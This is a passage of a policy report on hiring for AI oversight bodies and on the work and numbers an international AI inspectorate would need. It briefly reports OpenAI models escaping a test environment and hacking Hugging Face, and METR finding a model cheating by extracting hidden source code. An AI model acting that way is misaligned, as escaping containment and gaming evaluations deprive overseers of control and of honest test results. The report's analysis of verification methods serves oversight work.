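| May 2025 | 100 | 140 by the end of 2025 |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | 35 more by the end of 2025 |
| July 2026 | 145 | 38 more, if the 2027 budget allows |

The office grew by about 85 people in 26 months, or a little over three a month. It reached 140 but missed the later target of about 160 by the end of 2025, and was still 15 short in July 2026.

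Many of the office's staff do not check models, because the office also promotes AI in industry, health and robotics. In December 2024, only about 30 of its 85 staff were working on the AI Act. By July 2026, the two units that matter most for enforcement had 72 people, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Other counts differ slightly, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models.

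Soares reported on 30 July 2026 that the Commission had proposed adding 38 people to the office, but that the posts depended on the 2027 budget. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applicants published that summer, supports this account. It offers about 40 jobs over the course of 2027 and allows the Commission to postpone or cancel the recruitment. Some reports made the expansion sound closer than it was. For example, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies.

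### The two hardest posts to fill

The office opened in June 2024 with all but two of its leading posts filled, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). The head of the office and the head of the regulation unit had both worked on AI policy at the Commission. The vacant posts were head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser, the two that a career in policy least obviously prepares someone for.

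The safety unit had no permanent head for eighteen months. In December 2025 the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). An experienced official may be a reasonable choice to run a unit of mostly technical staff, but some critics had hoped for an outside scientist.

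The Commission took longer to find a scientific adviser. It first looked among its own staff. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticized this decision because an EU institution was very unlikely to already employ anyone with the right expertise. The Commission then advertised the job in late 2024. By May 2025 it had received dozens of applications but had not appointed anyone.

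The office finally chose Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific advisor. He is an Oxford professor who works on verifying and controlling systems that behave partly at random, including autonomous ones (University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*). His appointment became public in the last days before the enforcement powers began, more than a year and a half after applications closed. The office therefore spent nearly all of its two years of preparation without the person meant to lead its scientific work on testing models.

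### Why hiring was slow

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Transformer found that posts advertised in 2025 paid between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn a million dollars or more. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped shape the AI Act, said the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI experts can earn. András Baneth, a consultant who specializes in EU staffing, said the Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to offer more to a candidate it particularly wants. The OPCW could compete on pay in 1997, when its P-4 inspectors took home more than a typical American chemical engineer.

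EU staff pay very little tax, which makes the salaries more attractive than they look. But a lab employee who paid half of a million-dollar package in tax would still keep more than four times the office's top advertised salary. The jobs on offer for 2027 are also insecure, because the first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of at most six years.

The office pays much less than the labs, but this evidence doesn't show how many people turned it down for that reason. The salaries are decent by academic standards, so the pay probably deters senior engineers at the labs more than it deters university researchers.

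The slowness of the process is easier to document, because the Commission's own announcements show it. The office advertised for technology specialists in March 2024. Nine months later, in the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024), that recruitment was still under way. Risto Uuk, head of EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. (The institute also gives money to Transformer's publisher.)

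Applicants to the 2026 call had to fill in a form by 8 September and also register in a separate database run by the EU's personnel selection office. When a post becomes vacant, the AI Office searches the forms for the best matches. It may then invite those people to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both, but an invitation does not guarantee a job. Because the posts are for 2027, an applicant who met the deadline would wait nearly four months at the least, and possibly more than a year. Someone who already works in Brussels can tolerate that wait, but an engineer with another offer is unlikely to.

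Applicants under the 2026 call must be citizens of an EU country, which excludes British and American researchers as well as the many Indian and Chinese ones. Siddhi Pal, who studies the AI workforce at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality was "very small" and that even a larger hiring budget would not change this.

EU rules allow institutions to employ non-EU nationals under certain conditions, but the Commission had reason to be wary of using that exception. In 2023 it chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as chief economist, a job that would have given her a say in fines on big technology companies. Kroet reports that the Commission cited the exception to its critics, but Scott Morton withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from the French president. For the scientific adviser's post, the Commission said it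 would prefer a European. The office lists Abate under Italy among its outside experts, so his appointment satisfied that preference even though he works in Britain.

The evidence that national balance slowed hiring is weaker. Transformer reported that pressure to keep a balance among the 27 nationalities had delayed hiring. Baneth doubted that any formal rule existed and thought an unspoken political wish for a varied staff was "much more likely". The 2026 call sets no national quotas. An informal preference could still matter when managers choose between two good candidates, but nobody has shown that the office lost a particular specialist because of it.

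The advertised jobs are in Brussels, which may also make hiring harder. According to Pal, Europeans with these skills often move to the United States for higher pay or choose European centres of AI such as London, Paris or Amsterdam. It is hard to tell how much the city itself matters, since researchers would probably move to Brussels if a leading lab opened a large office there and paid what it pays elsewhere.

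Money also limited how many posts the office could offer. In February 2024 the Commission planned to pay for about 100 staff by moving funds within an existing digital programme, prompting questions from member states (Kroet, 2024, *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*). In November 2025 the office wanted another 53 people, partly to centralize enforcement of the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). Yet when enforcement began nine months later, the Commission was still waiting for a budget that would pay for 38. Faster recruitment would not have helped with those posts. The OPCW had a similar problem before 1997, when its member states held back the money for training until enough of them had ratified the treaty.

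### Whom the office did attract

Despite these obstacles, the office hired some of the people it wanted. Two recruitment rounds that began in 2024 brought in 27 technology specialists. The first member of the safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research institute RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute, which has grown faster than the EU office. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025.

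These examples show that a public body can recruit from a leading AI company on civil-service pay, though three hires are too few to show how often it succeeds. Transformer describes only one of the three, Möller, as coming from such a company. Some people presumably accept less money because they want to help enforce the first comprehensive law on AI.

The office also buys expertise. In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for €9 million of technical support, divided into six contracts, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Five of them cover particular risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The office wanted outside help with monitoring compliance, especially assessing the risks that models pose, according to the official notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender.

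A group led by the AI safety organization FAR.AI won a contract covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and will supply test questions and assessments of frontier models (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). SecureBio (2026), another member of the group, will develop the biological tests and has done similar work for the US government. The consultancy Technopolis is working on risks to society under a separate contract (Technopolis Group, *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office*, 2026).

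Contractors can supply a team that already works together, and their employees presumably do not have to meet the citizenship rule for Commission staff. But buying expertise was not especially quick, as SecureBio announced its selection in February 2026, nine months after the Commission invited bids. The office still needs enough experts of its own to judge the quality of a contractor's tests.

A third source of help is the Scientific Panel, whose 60 independent experts advise the office and can be appointed by it to evaluate models. They have signed declarations of confidentiality. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page lists one member under Egypt, so the panel can include people whom the office would struggle to employ. Like the experts on UNMOVIC's roster, panel members are not full-time staff, although UNMOVIC trained everyone on its roster together for a month. On 9 October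 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

### How many people are enough

The Commission says publicly that the office is technically strong and will become stronger. After Anthropic revealed its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, an MEP asked whether the EU had the capacity to enforce its rules. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, replied that the safety unit had over 40 people and that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Virkkunen added that the EU's cybersecurity agency was helping. The Commission said it had requested 38 more people because the office needed them to carry out its new enforcement tasks efficiently.

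Critics think the office needs far more staff. Axel Voss, a German MEP who worked on the AI Act, called in December 2024 for over 200 people in the compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. He took the figure from the Commission's target for the team that enforces its rules on online platforms, and argued that AI deserved the same ambition. The comparison is politically fair, but the figure is not an estimate of how many people it takes to check a frontier model. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

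Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that also belongs to FAR.AI's group of contractors, told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. This seems the most practical course while the office is small, because 38 people can examine a handful of models far more closely than they could examine every general-purpose model on the market.

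The office also faces legal uncertainty that more staff would not resolve. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was unclear whether the office could act, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The investigation also found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. That autumn, Voss was still complaining that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

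If the 2027 budget funds all 38 posts and the office fills them without losing anyone, the two units will have about 110 people at the end of that year. That would be a little over half the number Voss asked for, two years after his deadline.

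## The UK AI Security Institute and METR: higher pay and fewer restrictions

In August 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff, roughly twice as many as the European AI Office had that autumn. The institute tests the most capable AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It pays more than the civil service normally does and can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical posts. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, also tests frontier models and pays far more than either public body. It had only 35 people in the summer of 2026, and its founder said she could not find enough good candidates.

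### From £100 million to 250 staff

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even them, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He announced the institute that November. Transformer reports that it began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. By May 2026 the institute had £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year.

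Some of the institute's senior staff came from AI labs. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind and became chief scientist, and Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, became chief technology officer. The institute was originally called the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

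An older page on the AI Security Institute's website mentions over 30 technical staff. The number had reached about 90 by August 2025, and in mid-2026 the institute put it at over 100. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, but was probably counting only technical staff.

The institute grew to 250 people in the 21 months after Sunak's announcement, or about twelve a month, compared with three a month at the AI Office. The true rate was somewhat lower, because a government taskforce had begun recruiting before the institute opened. Only about a third of the 250 were technical, so the institute added roughly four technical people a month. Growth then seems to have slowed, unless the actual number behind "over 100" is much larger.

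### Why the institute hired faster

Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. A notice for a senior research post from DSIT, the institute's former parent department, also offers an employer pension contribution of 28.97 per cent. The top salary is well above the $120,000 that the AI Office advertised in 2025, but British income tax and national insurance reduce it to about £89,000, or $119,000, while EU staff pay very little tax. For the best-paid specialists, the two offers are therefore much closer after tax. Pay may have helped the institute compete with other British employers, but it probably explains little of its lead over the AI Office.

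The evidence for faster procedures is better. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that its founders had deliberately freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like a startup. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, partly supports the institute's account. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says the institute approached the Commission in 2024 because it wanted to recruit some of the most sought-after people in their fields.

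Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that the institute piloted "Class Approvals", which allowed quicker hiring within the usual standards for interviews and oversight. The institute says technical applicants still face one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. Wallich also thinks some well-meant civil service practices, such as hiding candidates' names, can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. Neither he nor the Commission says how much time the new procedures saved.

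The institute says in its adverts that it can employ "nearly all nationalities" for many technical roles. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, leads its red team, which attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. The AI Office's 2026 call for applicants would have excluded him unless he also held an EU passport. But Wallich says security clearance takes a long time and can prevent experts who have not lived in Britain for many years from sharing what they know in classified settings.

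The institute also presents its senior researchers and its access to unreleased models as reasons to join. In April 2026, it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Researchers who want to study the newest systems without working for a lab have few other places to go, but there is little evidence of how many people joined for this access or to work with Irving or Leung.

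The work itself may matter too. Risto Uuk told Transformer that many of the British staff may be able to focus entirely on advanced models because they have no law to enforce. Many researchers would probably prefer that to checking companies' paperwork.

### How long people stay

According to The New York Times, many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". The phrase suggests they do not expect to stay for a whole career, though there seem to be no published figures for turnover or average length of service. Wallich says rigid promotion structures can frustrate public-sector staff.

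The AI Security Institute's leadership has changed. In August 2026 the interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and was replaced by Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)). A month later Leung became vice-chair and took on a second role as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). In October the institute was inviting expressions of interest in the post of research director. These moves are weak evidence of how long an ordinary engineer stays, and both Beaumont and Leung continued to work for the government.

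### METR's 35 people

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR is best known for a chart showing that the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and found that the model repeatedly cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code to find the answers.

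METR's pay and staff have grown, according to its job notices. The early staff numbers come from *Technical Recruiter* and *Senior Software Engineer*, and the 2024 salaries come from a METR research notice. In 2026, METR offered a base salary of up to $503,116 for its main technical job and was open to paying "very experienced and exceptional researchers" much more (METR, 2026).

| Date | Staff | Job advertised | Salary range |
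|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 20 | Research engineer | $180,000–$420,000 |
| Spring 2025 | about 25 | Senior software engineer | $240,558–$318,138 |
| Summer 2026 | 35 | Member of technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 |

Even the lowest salary in METR's 2026 range is almost one and a half times the British institute's maximum for specialists. According to METR's *Careers* page, it can also sponsor American work visas without entering the annual lottery, and its selection process usually includes an in-person trial of about two days. METR has therefore avoided most of the obstacles that slowed the AI Office, yet it grew by less than one person a month between late 2024 and the summer of 2026.

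金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's report on its July 2026 visit to METR, says that Barnes wanted a team many times larger. She said METR could raise the money for one but could not find the people. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, and that he would be very happy if the field were ten times as large.

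If Barnes is right, an inspectorate that matched METR's salaries would still have trouble filling its posts. But her account is not entirely disinterested, because an interview about unfilled jobs is a good way to attract applicants. METR may also be partly responsible for its slow growth, since it had about 20 people before it advertised for its first dedicated recruiter.

METR also mostly looks for people who can already do the work. In one 2026 notice, it asks for at least eight years' experience for an engineer to run its cloud computing. The IAEA also hires experienced people, but then spends about six months teaching them to inspect. An AI inspectorate that offered similar training could consider good engineers whom METR would turn down, although it would need time and instructors. Some training already exists outside METR. Wallich now manages the relaunch of the Astra Fellowship, a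 programme for AI safety researchers that aims to ease the hiring bottleneck.

### What the salaries leave out

METR's offers are still far below what a lab can pay, because they do not include shares. METR describes its pay as competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco area "excluding equity". At a fast-growing lab, shares can be worth far more than the salary. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 it could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The New York Times. Hogarth, an early investor, joined the British institute and then sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest, a choice he called "expensive".

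METR's experience therefore shows only that a salary of half a million dollars does not attract enough people, and a higher salary might. Barnes's claim that she can raise the money she needs would be more convincing if METR had offered a million dollars and still failed to fill its posts. METR's openness to paying a few exceptional researchers more is a much weaker test.

The effect on METR is the same whether the people it wants are scarce everywhere or work for the labs, but the remedy differs. Higher pay could bring in people who already have the skills, whereas only training can produce new experts. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, 37 times METR's entire staff, signed an open letter warning that AI might be advancing faster than humans could control it. Many of them probably lack the skills to evaluate a model, and signing a letter is much easier than resigning.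 Still, the letter suggests that a fair number of knowledgeable and worried people remain at the labs.

Some people leave for reasons other than money. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that he was joining METR because the public cannot see what happens inside AI companies and he wanted to show that independent checks are possible. He does not mention pay. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Josh Engels was making a similar move from Google DeepMind, and METR now lists him among its 25 technical staff.

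Chris Painter, METR's president, expects more lab employees to join if governments create a clear system of regulation. This is encouraging for an inspectorate, which would have legal authority that METR lacks. But the AI Office had trouble hiring despite its legal authority.

An inspectorate would also have to compete with the organizations that already evaluate models, which rely on some of the same experts. METR receives donations from the British institute and has a contract to advise the AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI. If an international body hired ten of METR's technical staff, it would gain a good team, but the institute and the AI Office would lose some of the outside help they depend on.

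### Working by agreement with the labs

METR says in a 2026 job notice, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, that it is widely seen as "the obvious candidate to verify conditional pause agreements", under which AI developers would stop work in certain circumstances. It also acknowledges that it cannot yet run evaluations consistently enough, or on a large enough scale, for a formal role in regulation.

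METR also depends largely on the labs' consent. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on the removed material.

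The British institute has no regulatory power either, and the labs do not tell it how they train their best models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. Working with the labs' consent probably makes recruitment easier, because researchers can test a lab's models without becoming its adversary and can more comfortably go back to work there. Such moves would be a concern for an inspectorate, because an inspector who hopes for a job at a lab has a reason to be lenient.

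Neither organization has to satisfy rival states. The UK institute recruits partly from British intelligence agencies, and Beaumont came from GCHQ and returned there. That background is useful to the institute, but after the spying accusations against UNSCOM, a rival government would have an obvious reason to refuse an inspector who had it. METR strongly prefers its technical staff to work in Berkeley, and it does not have to recruit from many countries. An international inspectorate could borrow METR's work trials and the institute's quicker approvals, but it would also need inspectors whom both the United States and China would admit.

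## The work of an AI inspector and the people who could do it

METR and Britain's AI Security Institute mostly test models. Inspectors under an international agreement would probably spend more time on the chips that train and run those models. Data and code are easy to copy and hide, but a frontier model needs thousands of specialized chips, which fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. No AI inspectorate exists yet, so the published designs for checking such an agreement are the best guide to the job.

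Two of these designs are especially detailed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, concentrates on the technical checks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), an Oxford University report, gives more detail on what human inspectors can do. In both designs, a state declares what its data centres are doing, and someone then has to check that the declaration is true and complete.

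States could do part of this work without inspectors, for example with satellites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten methods and separates those a state can use alone from those that need access to another state's sites or an agreement about its hardware.

### Counting chips

The simplest job is to visit a data centre and check that the declared chips are there. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start doing this immediately if states let them in. They would count the chips, compare each one's unique identifier with the declared list and install cameras to make sure none left the building. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests that the list could also cover memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment, much as nuclear plants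 itemize their material for the IAEA.

Inspectors would also look for things the list omits. Baker and colleagues mention hidden rooms, concealed power cables and backup generators without meters. A site that draws much more electricity than its declared chips need may have undeclared ones. For this work, an inspector needs to know how a data centre is laid out and wired, but not how to train a model. Harack and colleagues expect states to tolerate such visits fairly well, because an inspector without instruments sees little beyond the building's layout, the equipment and its connections.

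Nobody can examine every chip on every visit, since there are already millions of them. Harack and colleagues think inspectors should check all of a data centre's hardware once, then return for smaller jobs such as examining equipment the owner has repaired.

Random checks can cover a large site quickly. If someone has altered 1 per cent of the chips in a building, an inspector who examines 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one altered chip. That chance is almost the same whether the building holds 10,000 chips or 100,000. But random checks only help if the inspector can recognize an altered chip.

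### Looking for tampering

A technician could sometimes check whether chips have been tampered with by inspecting a seal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this check as easy if manufacturers design the chips so that tampering leaves visible traces. Some chips also offer electronic evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes "platform attestation", which can show an outsider that a chip is a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates.

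That evidence is much weaker if the inspectorate suspects the manufacturer of helping a state to cheat. Hardware-security specialists, who study how people tamper with chips and how to stop them, would then have to take a sample of chips apart. According to Baker and colleagues, the specialists would strip off a chip's layers, which can number up to 100, scan them with an electron microscope and compare the result with the claimed design. They would also have to search the design for deliberate weaknesses and check the firmware, the basic software stored on the chip. The semiconductor industry already does similar work when it investigates faulty products or disputes over intellectual property. But reliably matching a scanned AI chip to its design is still a research problem.

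Official certificates can't replace this work. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection on an Intel security chip that had a high security certification.

The same specialists would have to examine the inspectorate's own equipment together with experts from the inspected state. Baker and colleagues warn that a monitoring device could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. No government is likely to dismiss that risk after the reports of American antennas inside UNSCOM's equipment.

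### Monitoring network traffic

A network tap copies some of the data passing between servers or chips. Analysts would compare the copies with the traffic that the declared work should have produced. Inspectors on site would install the taps, check that nobody had interfered with them and make sure the machines had no other way to communicate. A technician who already works on data-centre networks could probably learn this work in a few months.

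The analysis is much harder. One tap could fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds, so it could keep only samples, and the data might be encrypted. An analyst would have to establish from these samples that the machines had run the declared program and nothing else. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. Anyone who works on it needs to understand both the network and the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Engineers who build large training systems are more likely than auditors to have this knowledge.

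### Re-running declared work

While training a model, a developer regularly saves copies of it, called checkpoints. The inspectorate could choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them and see whether it got roughly the same result. For a model already in use, it could re-run a random sample of users' requests. It would do this on computers that both sides had secured, to keep the model from leaking.

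A competent machine-learning engineer could run these tests, but interpreting them takes more experience. A developer might hide finished results in the training data and write code that copies them into the model, so that the model appears to learn. It could also join records from different training runs. An honest developer's results might not match either, because the same program can give slightly different results on different chips. Inspectors have to decide whether a mismatch is cheating or noise, and invent new tests as developers find new tricks. Baker and colleagues list more than a dozen possible safeguards but say it is unclear which would be enough.

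Re-running declared work cannot reveal work that the developer never declared. To find undeclared work, Baker and colleagues suggest measuring how much power the chips use and checking whether the declared work accounts for it. This is difficult because a chip may use less than 1 per cent of its theoretical capacity or about 90 per cent, depending on the job and how well engineers have set it up. Most of the people who know what is normal are the labs' own engineers, whose job is to get more work out of each chip.

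Software may take over some of the analysis. Baker and colleagues consider using AI agents as auditors, partly because an inspectorate could wipe an agent's memory after it had seen confidential material. The inspectorate might have to physically isolate human auditors, which would make them harder to recruit. In 2025 the researchers could not say when agents would be capable and reliable enough. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so finding one that rival states would both trust may now be the harder problem.

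### Interviewing staff

Interviews need no new technology. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a secret project on that scale would involve many people who might reveal it or contradict one another. Inspectors would keep to an agreed list of subjects. They could show an employee part of the company's declaration and ask whether it matched what the employee knew. To protect whistleblowers, an agreement could require many employees to visit an office controlled by the inspectorate, each for the same length of time, so that their employer could not tell who had reported something.

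An AI inspector would need the same tact and language skills as a chemical weapons inspector, along with enough technical knowledge to notice an implausible answer. An experienced auditor or investigator could probably learn the technical part with help from a specialist.

Interview results would be hard to rely on. A government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and Harack and colleagues see severe limits to interviews when the stakes are high. There will also be fewer human witnesses as AI does more of the labs' research.

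### Who could do each task

The table divides the work by the skills it needs. Neither research team divides it this way, so the boundaries are debatable.

| Work | Auditors, data-centre engineers and technicians | Hardware-security specialists | Frontier machine-learning researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Count, compare identifiers, install cameras, look for hidden equipment | Detect forged identifiers | – |
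| Checking for tampering | Check seals and enclosures | Take chips apart, examine designs and firmware | – |
| Monitoring traffic | Install and maintain taps | Make sure the taps are secure | Work out what the chips were running |
| Re-running work | Operate the secured computers | Secure those computers | Design tests and judge mismatches |
| Interviewing | Question staff and check records | Prepare questions about hardware | Prepare questions about training |

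People with the right background could probably learn the tasks in the second column in months. The IAEA takes about six months to teach a nuclear professional to inspect, and the OPCW's first course lasted 20 weeks. An engineer who has run a data centre would start with a similar advantage, but teaching that engineer to find a backdoor in a chip design would take years.

The mix of staff would also depend on what the agreement prohibited. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on the computation used to train a model. Inspectors would check such limits mainly by finding chips and establishing how their owners use them. An agreement that required safety tests would need more people who can judge models, as METR's staff do. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson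 Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) points out that an inspector would then have to decide whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical weapons inspector can often just check whether a substance is present.

### How many inspectors

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an inspectorate visits 50 data centres four times a year, with teams of six who stay for ten days. That makes 200 visits and 12,000 person-days a year. If each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field, the inspectorate needs 120 inspectors, about as many as the OPCW hired from its first training group.

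Now suppose the organization keeps two inspectors at every site day and night. A year has 8,760 hours, and one person works about 1,600 of them, so each position takes about five and a half people. Two positions at each of 50 sites require about 550 inspectors.

| Illustrative arrangement | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|
| 50 sites, two visits a year | 60 |
| 50 sites, four visits a year | 120 |
| 200 sites, four visits a year | 480 |
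| 50 sites, two people always present | about 550 |

These figures leave out managers and analysts at headquarters. They also assume that everyone who trains goes on to serve. At the OPCW's initial yield of 78 per cent, an inspectorate would have to train about 154 people to get 120.

Little published work exists to compare them with. Harack and colleagues say the visits they recommend are feasible with "a reasonable number of inspectors", but do not give a number. They refer readers to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 calculations, which relate the number of inspectors to the amount of hardware and the desired chance of catching a cheat.

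Existing inspectorates offer a rough check. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the OPCW now has about 100 inspectors and the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The example has only 200 visits, but each takes 60 person-days, far more than the four to ten hours of an IAEA visit to a power plant. For a permanent presence, the best precedent is the missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, where 30 American inspectors lived for thirteen years under a 1987 treaty. Keeping two people on duty at all hours takes only eleven staff per site, but stationing 30 inspectors at each of 50 data centres would take 1,500.

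The choice between visits and a permanent presence depends largely on how far inspectors can trust remote monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on a monitoring network, with inspectors routinely visiting the most important sites and following up anomalies. But *Article VII*, If Anyone Builds It's commentary on a draft treaty, warns that current monitoring technology probably has weaknesses that chip owners could exploit. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips at first, and make fewer inspections once secure chips were available. If they are right, an inspectorate would need the most people in its first years, when its staff would be smallest.

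Fifty sites may also be too few. The same proposal would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many companies and universities could afford. Unless the owners moved their chips into a few large data centres, there would be far more than 50 places to watch. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to train a large model across many small sites.

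The need for scarce specialists grows more slowly than the total. If each visiting team of six had one machine-learning researcher, one hardware-security specialist and four people with more common skills, the 120 inspectors would include 20 of each specialist. Most of the 550 could be technicians, because their main job would be to make sure nobody moved or altered the equipment.

### Where the people are

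Very few people work on AI verification today. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Naci Cankaya describes a workshop in Berkeley, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, of about 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and non-profits. Cankaya calls the field "tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding" and lists the people it needs, including chip and network engineers, cryptographers and veterans of arms control. Some specialists presumably did not attend, and some attendees may have had other main jobs, so 40 is not a count of the whole field.

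Other evidence suggests that the field is small. The same names keep appearing in its main publications. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the RAND paper and the Oxford report, and Aaron Scher co-wrote the Oxford report and the draft agreement. Both took part in an expert discussion for the UN Scientific Advisory Board, along with the two studies' lead authors. Baker and colleagues found that, in early 2025, hardly anyone was working on most of the technical problems they listed. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring hardware, which would pay about 16 researchers for a year at $250,000 each.

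In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University gathered about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students for two days to study what past arms control treaties could teach AI governance. Some could become good inspectors or planners, but attending the event does not show that a person can check a chip. A fair guess is that several dozen people work seriously on AI verification, or perhaps one or two hundred if part-time contributors count.

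Hardware security is a much older and larger profession, although there seems to be no reliable count of its members. Many work for chip companies, universities, intelligence agencies and defence contractors. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024, which suggests that much of the expertise is inside the manufacturers. University specialists told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to test their products.

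Recruiting from these employers creates problems for an inspectorate. A specialist from Nvidia might have to look for faults in a former colleague's design, and a rival state could easily refuse to admit someone from an intelligence agency. University researchers are probably the easiest to accept, but there are fewer of them, and even they would need some new training. Many of the security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that verifying an AI agreement differed from their usual work, in which they can normally trust somebody, such as the chip's designer or the data centre's operator. Under an AI agreement, a government could get all of these parties to cheat together.

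Machine-learning researchers are easier to find. The published lists of contributors to GPT-4, Gemini and Meta's Llama 3 contain 2,070 names. Some people may appear twice, and many did not do research. Still, at least several hundred people have helped to build a frontier model, and the number has surely grown since those lists appeared. To hire 20 people from these lists, an inspectorate would have to persuade about 1 per cent of those named to leave the labs.

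China has many skilled AI researchers and chip engineers, but few seem to be thinking about treaties. Cankaya reports that the workshop's participants considered a treaty-oriented verification community in mainland China "essentially nonexistent", though they saw the beginnings of one in AI safety. But people meeting in California may not know about work inside the Chinese government. China also has experience with other inspections, having hosted training for both the OPCW and UNMOVIC. It could probably bring its arms control officials and engineers together fairly quickly, but there is little sign that it has decided to.

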